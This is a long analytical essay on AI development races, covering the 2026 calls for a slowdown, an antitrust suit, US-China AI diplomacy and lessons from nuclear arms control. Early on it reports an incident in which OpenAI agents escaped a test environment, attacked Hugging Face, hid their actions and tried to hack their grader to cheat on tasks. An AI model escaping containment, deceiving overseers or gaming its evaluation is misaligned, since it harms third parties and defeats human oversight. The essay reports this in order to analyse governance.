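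Dario Amodei believes that competition can improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" that works partly through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from someone with a stake in the claim, but safety frameworks have spread. Anthropic published one in 2023, and eleven other companies have followed. GovAI notes that such documents became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

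### The September 2026 calls for a slowdown

The best-documented test of whether rivals can hold back together began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

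That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a contained test environment and attacked Hugging Face in order to cheat on their tasks. They hid what they were doing, sacrificed individual agents for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the incident prompted Amodei's warning that rogue agents could take over the internet. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* gives two further causes of the alarm, which are an Anthropic report on users who had sought help with research relevant to bioweapons and the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger.

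Amodei had opposed a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers could not have used the time. He did not cite competition from rivals. He said that studying the weak models of that period to understand dangerous ones was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers now have something to study. He estimated that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

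His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to match it. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Oreskovic (2026) reports that Altman told Fortune the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and that he hinted at a joint plan. Altman accepted that the shift would have a cost and delayed OpenAI's stock-market listing.

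Having an outside evaluator inside each company matters more than it may seem to, because the evaluator could reveal the hidden progress that makes a safe pace hard to keep in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But evaluators only observe, and the first step doesn't require any company to slow down.

Critics doubted the motives of companies that supported a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial rivalry produces a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Trent calls the word "frontier" a moat, a barrier that protects the leader from competitors. A slowdown would suit the leading company if it froze everyone's position. This doesn't show that the danger is invented, but it makes support from companies further behind, such as Musk's, better evidence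 of real concern than support from the leader.

### The antitrust dispute

Competition law, which restricts agreements among rivals, was an obstacle to Amodei's second step. He asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by granting a narrow waiver. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. As Huamani reports, they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, mostly on 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They also cite the employees' statement of July as an early sign of coordination. The plaintiffs do not object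 to a company slowing down on its own.

The complaint is nearly the opposite of the crowding-out argument. The subscribers say consumers are harmed if progress is slower "than competition would otherwise produce", while critics of the race think competition makes progress too fast. The obvious remedy is an agreement to slow down, but the subscribers say the law forbids one.

The suit may be weak on its facts, since the companies' leaders mostly endorsed an idea in public, and the subscribers would have to show that this amounted to an agreement. It could still discourage talks, because advising a company to avoid its rivals is safe legal advice even if the suit fails. Sharing research on safeguards is legally safer than agreeing on how fast to improve products, which looks much more like an ordinary cartel. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts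 about this for *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance would leave room for some cooperation without a new law.

### What the companies have done since

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu describes its "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start". The same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding.

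Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. On 19 October it published plans for a policy framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It has also kept releasing models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In his second essay, published the same day, Amodei proposed that the law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and a controlled pace at the frontier.

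The pause is the largest sacrifice any of these companies has made for the slowdown they endorsed, and Anthropic made it without an agreement. But it only covers general release, so Anthropic can still use new models internally to speed up its research. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary of 2 December, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI also says it wants to pace development. He complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

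### Telling competition apart from haste, profit and disagreement

A company with no rivals might have behaved much the same way. It would still lose revenue each week a finished model went unsold, its engineers could still be impatient, and its managers could still believe the danger was small. If those are the real causes, an agreement among competitors would achieve less than its supporters hope.

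Each explanation predicts a different pattern of testing. If a company tests its models for eight weeks in quiet periods but only three when a rival is about to launch, competition is the likely cause. If it always tests for three weeks, haste or profit is a better explanation. If it cuts testing after its own research finds less danger than expected, it has changed its mind about the risk. Checking this would require comparing the length and depth of each model's testing with the dates of rival launches. Embedded evaluators could collect those figures in the same way at every company.

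Profit and competition are hard to separate because investors care about both. Martin describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, but he also points to the stock market, where AI shares fell after the September announcements. Shareholders might punish a monopoly for a delay too, though less if customers had nowhere else to go. On 19 November, Anthropic completed what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever, and it announced its pause eleven days later. The pause therefore did not reduce what the IPO raised, but Anthropic now has public shareholders who can object.

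The September episode is some evidence that the companies' earlier speed was due partly to their beliefs about risk, and not only to rivalry. They were still rivals in September, but the evidence of danger had changed, and within weeks leaders who had resisted slowing down were asking for it. Rivalry then limited how they acted on their new beliefs. They quickly adopted evaluators, which required little sacrifice, but left limits on the pace of progress to a future agreement or law.

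Laboratory experiments could separate the causes more cleanly, because a researcher can pay players the same amount for finishing and change only whether they have a rival. In experiments, players who are behind take more risks, which is consistent with a leading company being the first to call for restraint. But those experiments did not reproduce the choice an AI company faces between its market position and harm to everyone else.

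Anthropic's pause may be more informative. If Anthropic resumes general release before finishing its safety work because a competitor has launched something better, that will be strong evidence that competition overrides caution. If OpenAI and Google also hold back, the companies are in something closer to a coordination game. If they carry on and Anthropic still waits until its safeguards are ready, the pressure to match rivals is weaker than Anthropic assumed in its February policy.

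## Whether the United States and China are racing

Amodei wants American companies to slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. That limit matters much more if China is racing than if it isn't. People who debate whether the two countries are racing often treat three questions as one: whether the countries compete in AI, whether both governments are trying to build superintelligence, and whether either is giving up precautions to win.

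Hardly anyone disputes that the United States and China compete in AI. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI policy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. China's State Council set a target of reaching a world-leading level in AI by 2030 in its 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

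### What each government says it wants

The clearest official call for a race to AGI is still the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation, but the commission only advises Congress. The Action Plan, which is policy, instead argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country could achieve most of this and still face a strong rival, so the plan doesn't depend on a decisive strategic advantage.

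President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins sounds more like a race to a finishing line. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, he repeated it to reporters in Ireland and added that he wanted to keep America's lead. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help to deal with the risks. He did not explain what winning would mean. *역겨운 음모, 中만 반겨"⋯트럼프, AI 속도조절론에 발끈* (정, 2026) reports that he posted the next day that China was the only country that would welcome the campaign against AI and data centres. He also called the industry a goose that lays golden eggs, which is an argument about growth and does not depend on having a rival.

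The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its word for all AI, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. So when the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September, they were not announcing plans to build superintelligence in the sense used here. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but in its own statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) on ChinaTechNews.com, China's State Council calls the same body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

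Chinese state plans mostly concern the use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life, and sets targets for how widely people use AI agents and devices by 2027 and 2030. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge an October 2025 news report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, but still conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States.

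"In public" matters because a government with a secret programme would talk the same way. Rendall and colleagues also look at behaviour, and they don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers even publish the weights of some of their best models, which a state seeking sole control of AGI would probably forbid. This is decent evidence that Beijing isn't now seeking a decisive advantage through AI, but it is a poor guide to next year, because a government can change its policy much faster than it can build data centres.

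Beijing's calls for cooperation are weak evidence of whether China is racing. In November the Chinese ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, urged both countries to make cooperation the main theme of their relations and to extend it in technology, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Phoenix Television report. He may well have meant it, but a country that was behind and racing hard would also want the leader to cooperate.

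A government's intentions may also matter less than this dispute implies. The United States could pursue superintelligence without a government plan if several American companies already plan to build it and the government removes obstacles to their work.

### The case that the race is largely a story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, makes the best-known case against the idea of a race in his book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote him as concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 follow-up he wrote with Lu, Snell and Hashim, examines technology companies and their leaders as power brokers in the supposed race.

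Drawing on both works, Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They think some people who tell this story probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat on purpose. They compare the industry to earlier groups that had privileged information, had a narrow interest in confrontation, and exaggerated foreign dangers. An AI company can point to a Chinese rival to argue against regulation or ask for public money.

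That is a good reason to discount what the companies say about China, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and they have more reason than most to follow Chinese laboratories closely. The argument is much stronger against the claim that the Chinese *state* is racing to superintelligence than against the claim that Chinese companies are trying to catch up with American ones, which they plainly are.

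Katja Grace, a researcher who runs surveys of AI experts, has a different objection. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, published in Time in 2023, she accepts that people might rush but denies that rushing would be in their interest. She argues that one side can come out ahead in an ordinary arms race, whereas here the winner might be the AI. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully, but one person may sprint because he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than his neighbour. Her argument bears on whether a government *should* race. It can't show that no government is racing, because people sometimes act against their own interest.

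### Chips for a rival

American chip policy is the best available test of whether the US government expects the first country with AGI to dominate the world. If it did, it would be unlikely to sell China the means of building AGI, yet the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there under licence. The H200 is a second-tier chip, but it is the most advanced one that Chinese buyers can get this way. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

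In November 2026 policy moved the other way, when the Commerce Department restricted chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need a licence for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule may slow some AI development in China. The Business Times reported that month, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to computing power in these data centres.

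The United States now sells China some chips while making it harder to rent others. This could be inconsistency caused by disagreement between the Treasury and Commerce departments. Bessent had voiced differences with the Commerce Secretary over chips, though he later played them down. It could also be a coherent policy for a long commercial contest, in which selling older chips keeps Chinese customers dependent on American suppliers and takes business from Chinese chipmakers. It does not seem like the policy of a government that expects the contest to be settled within two or three years.

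China's response supports the same conclusion. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tries to develop its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. A country racing to build AGI would buy every chip it could get. One preparing for decades of rivalry might accept slower progress now to stop depending on a supplier that can cut it off, as the new rule shows America can. Bessent has an interest in presenting American controls as firm and Chinese chips as poor, but the small number of orders is hard to reconcile with the view that Beijing is in a hurry.

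### Precautions given up for the sake of winning

Trump has openly named China as a reason not to regulate AI. In September he accepted that AI needs some rules but gave no specifics, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen". The next day he posted that the safeguard AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies. After meeting Xi Jinping later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

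Declining to add a precaution is different from removing one, although the result can be the same when the technology is changing quickly. The evidence for actual removal is more mixed. Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency targeted all federal probationary employees for dismissal, which meant losing most of the government's AI staff, including those working on safety. This weakened the government's ability to check the companies. But the dismissals were part of a general staff cut and would also have hurt an American effort to win a race. The Action Plan promised to remove regulation, though it also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks and fund research on controlling AI.

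In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow national rules since August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Beijing has kept these requirements despite the competition, which counts against the idea that it will drop any rule that slows its companies down. However, the rules mostly cover what a chatbot may say, so a government could enforce them strictly and still rush a system that might escape control.

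On this evidence, American leaders cite rivalry with China as a reason for refusing new safety rules, and they are probably sincere. There is no comparable evidence that China has relaxed its precautions to win, though Chinese policymaking is much harder for outsiders to observe.

### How belief can make a race real

A race can begin even if neither government wants one, as the game used earlier to compare models of deterrence shows. Suppose each state values winning at 1 and a catastrophe at −5. A state then does 0.425 better by racing than by holding back if its rival is racing, but 0.40 worse if its rival is holding back. It will therefore race if it thinks its rival is more than about 48 percent likely to be racing.

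If both states would prefer that neither raced, but each thinks the other is 50 percent likely to race, both will race. Each will soon see evidence that its suspicion was right. If each had started at 40 percent, both would have held back, and each would have seen evidence that the other was holding back too. A lobbyist could therefore change the outcome by raising a government's estimate ten points, without any new facts about the rival. Fear of the technology gives some protection against a race. When a catastrophe counts as −10, a state will race only if it thinks its rival is at least 73 percent likely to be racing.

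Governments have to judge each other's intentions from ambiguous evidence. When Washington restricts chip exports, it may only want to protect a lead, but Beijing can see an attempt to hold China back permanently. If Beijing then builds up its own chip industry, Washington can take this as proof that China is racing. In Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter, the danger is that governments could make a false story of a race come true by acting on it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, just as American fear of a Soviet lead in missiles once helped to produce a real build-up.

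It is also easier for a government to show that it is racing than that it isn't. It can announce a Manhattan Project, but it can't prove that it has no secret one without opening every building in the country. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe the result in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026): Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears that slowing down would leave China further behind.

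Wagman (2026), a former chair of Israel's authority on money laundering and terrorist financing, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries could both hold back without trusting each other. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. If the signs showed danger growing faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or stop specified kinds of work. The agreement would not limit the general speed of AI development. She admits that nobody could verify compliance perfectly, but wants the chance of being caught cheating to be high enough, and the consequences serious enough, that each country is better off keeping the agreement.

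This is more realistic than a global speed limit, but the warning signs she lists mostly appear inside a laboratory. Unusual growth in computing power is the easiest for a foreign government to notice. The share of research that AI does is probably the most important, and a company could hide it from its own government, let alone a rival's.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI when the September calls for a slowdown came. By 21 September, they had discussed it alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump received Xi at the White House three days later. They agreed to a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House summary quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication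 channel* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Neither government committed to slowing anything down.

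The incident channel could still be useful. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake it for an American cyberattack. A prompt warning could prevent that if Beijing believed it. Zhang and Du argue that both countries have an interest in containing such incidents before they spread through shared software and third countries, whether or not they trust each other. But they also point out that reporting a failure burdens whoever reports it and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. A government will be most tempted to keep quiet about the worst incidents. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that two months after the summit, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

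Bessent said before the next meeting that he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither side has committed to this yet, but it may be the most promising part of the talks. Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research could succeed even if arms control fails, because it makes whoever first deploys superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. Each country benefits if its rival's systems stay under control, so each has a selfish reason to share what it knows about controlling them. However, it is difficult to share a test without revealing how to build a stronger model.

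Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in four seconds could satisfy either one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

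Bessent said explicitly that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, which may be why both leaders could accept it. In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

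### Paris, the United Nations and Manchester

Other governments have tried to fill the gap. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", so a signatory could decide that testing was not appropriate and still keep its word. The Next Web's report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, notes that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

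UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked on 23 November for a global framework on AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His appeal is not binding, but it gives people a deadline against which to judge their governments.

A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. So far it is a British proposal with no agreed text, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact would at least be put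 to the two governments missing from the Paris Call, though one of them has just said that it opposes global rules.

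## How far the nuclear arms race is a guide

Both optimists and pessimists about a US-China agreement on AI appeal to the Cold War. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the scholars it covers don't consider AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has uses across the economy, but they do expect arms races in its military uses. Hatz argues that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But the comparison depends on getting the history right, and some of the popular lessons are too simple.

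### The security dilemma and the build-up

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), is the standard account of how states that try to protect themselves end up threatening others. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone but burglars, but states can rarely make themselves safer so harmlessly. Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping, but any fleet large enough for that could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies.

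Jervis compares states to hunters in a coordination game. They will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. A starving hunter is the most likely to leave, because he can't survive being let down. Similarly, a state's willingness to hold back depends on how much it would lose if its rival didn't. American officials disagreed about the size of that loss when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could tolerate a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

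Fear can also narrow the options that officials consider. In 1903 a British army memorandum examined whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis points out that it left out the possibility that neither would build. Tan's model of the AI race has the same gap, because it omits the option of waiting together.

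After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union sped up its bomb project. Its first test, in August 1949, surprised Washington and spurred the United States to develop the hydrogen bomb. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959 (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Defense Department count quoted in Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*. That count is more reliable than the Carnegie Endowment's (2005) figure of 31,700 for 1966, which it estimated before the government released its count. The Soviet stockpile peaked in 1986, but only estimates of its size exist. Time gives 40,159, which is too precise for an estimate. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, put the world total at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s.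 The United States had about 23,000 warheads by then, which implies a Soviet figure closer to 45,000.

The security dilemma explains the start of this build-up better than its size. Jervis argues that once each side could retaliate after any attack, neither had a purely military reason to match every increase by the other. He suggests other motives, such as wanting to look resolute, protecting interests abroad and satisfying the arms industry. AI companies also have reasons to expand that don't depend on foreign rivals.

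### The race against a German bomb

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany had excellent physicists, and chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But the German army gave up control of the country's nuclear project in 1942, when it no longer expected a bomb in time to affect the war, and the project stayed small. Late in 1944, American intelligence officers found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

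Writers on AI use the Manhattan Project to show that fear of a rival is enough to start a race. It also shows that a race can continue after its original reason is gone. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany had no bomb. Almost everyone else stayed, because by then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States races to get ahead and then slows down.

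In 1942 the Allies had good reason to fear a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly on the weapon would have been terrible, so the episode doesn't show that they were foolish to race. Their clearer mistake was waiting until late 1943 to set up a special mission to find out what Germany was doing.

Secrecy gave the Americans less of a lead than they expected, because Soviet spies were working inside the Manhattan Project. In a study that Hatz summarises, Ord argues that ideas would leak at a similar rate from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos. A leading project that left its safety work until just before it succeeded would therefore have little time to do it.

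### The failure of the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to a United Nations commission, told the delegates they had to choose between "the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

Baruch had adapted an earlier scheme, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The group that drafted it, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspections alone could not keep countries from building bombs. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread those plants among several countries, so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the report as relying on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment.

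Baruch made the plan harsher. He wanted to end the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threaten violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The Soviets would have to let their resources be surveyed at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until a later stage and could still back out. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both before the Americans decided whether to go ahead.

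The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months and punish violators under their own laws. The United States would have had to disarm first, with little assurance that nobody else was building a bomb. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

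According to Hatz, the RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This counts against Aschenbrenner's idea of securing an American lead in AI and then offering China terms. But a fairer plan would probably have failed in 1946 too. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Stalin was already committed to building his own bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, so they saw little reason to give it up. About a year before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

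Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that, even under better leaders, inspections thorough enough to reassure one side would have exposed the other's military secrets. They doubt that any scheme could have given Washington enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. But they warn against reading too much into a single case, and suggest that two equally armed powers might have reached a deal more easily. The United States and China are much closer to equality in AI than the superpowers were in nuclear weapons in 1946, so the failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence that the two countries can't agree.

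### The missile gap

In February 1960, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready by mid-1961. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Emery-Xu and his colleagues put the true number that year at 4.

By late 1961 the US government knew it was ahead of the Soviet Union, but it still deployed about 1,000 land-based missiles by 1967. The false estimate had helped to start programmes that the armed forces, the manufacturers and members of Congress now wanted for their own reasons. People usually tell this story to show that secrecy leads rivals to assume the worst and that better information would calm them. But it also suggests that proof China isn't racing to superintelligence might come too late to change what American companies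 build.

### Treaties that worked and one that didn't

The two superpowers signed their first agreements to limit long-range nuclear forces in 1972, 26 years after the Baruch Plan. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan*, published that year, presented the plan's failure in 1946 as a lesson for the next round of talks. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, treats the 1972 agreements as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate, but admits that the agreements didn't reduce the arsenals.

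Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 14,500 in early 2018, according to estimates by Kristensen and Norris quoted in Hypertextbook.

Treaties explain only part of the reduction in nuclear warheads. The American stockpile shrank by about 9,000 warheads between 1967 and 1989, although no treaty required it. Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements have traditionally left out warheads in storage and short-range weapons, and have not required countries to destroy the warheads they removed. Negotiators mostly limited missiles, bombers and submarines, which each side could count from a distance.

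According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted fewer nuclear states. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would look like.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's role in 1992.

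Many countries have apparently kept the ban on biological weapons even though it has no verification, so the usual lesson that such a ban is worthless goes a little too far. But it didn't restrain the country that others most needed it to restrain. Biological weapons are hard to police because a small laboratory can make them with equipment that also has peaceful uses. AI resembles both nuclear and biological weapons. Training a leading model takes a huge facility, as enriching uranium does, but someone who steals a finished model can alter it in an ordinary office.

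### The two technologies compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What can rivals count? | Missiles, bombers, submarines and large plants | Chips and data centres, but not what the models can do |
| Who owns it? | States | Mostly private companies |
| Does it have civilian value? | Some, mainly electricity and medicine | A great deal, often from the same systems that armies want |
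| Does possession alone give power? | It deters attack but seldom makes others obey | It can add to wealth, research and military strength every day |
| Is there a stable balance? | Yes, if both sides can retaliate after an attack | Nobody has found one |
| Can it act against its owner? | No, though people can misuse it | Possibly |
| Who suffers from an accident? | Mostly people nearby, unless it starts a war | Possibly everyone |

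Private ownership makes an AI agreement harder than a nuclear one. In 1946 the American government could offer to hand over its atomic plants because it controlled them. A government that offered to stop the training of large models today would have to impose the halt on companies with customers and shareholders. It would also give up medicines and economic growth, whereas few civilians lose anything when a government scraps a warhead.

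Zaidi and Dafoe add that the world had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki destroyed before the 1946 talks began. The harm from AI may not be as visible before governments have to act. The attack on Hugging Face is hardly comparable, because it hurt nobody. But Zaidi and Dafoe also judge that today's great powers know more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did then, and that their interests are less directly opposed.

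The two countries' shared interest in keeping AI under control should make agreement easier, and a weaker form of that interest existed in the Cold War. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a study by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz summarises, found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing secrets. Methods for controlling a superintelligence would presumably be more like those complex technologies than like permissive action links.

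### Why deterrence needs forces that survive

Mutual assured destruction requires each country to be able to retaliate after a first strike, which a large arsenal alone does not guarantee. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in known silos, every missile carries three warheads, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. Whoever fires first can destroy the other's entire force with 67 missiles and keep 33. In a crisis, each country then has a reason to fire first, because it knows the other has the same reason. If both also have missiles on submarines that nobody can find, firing first no longer prevents retaliation.

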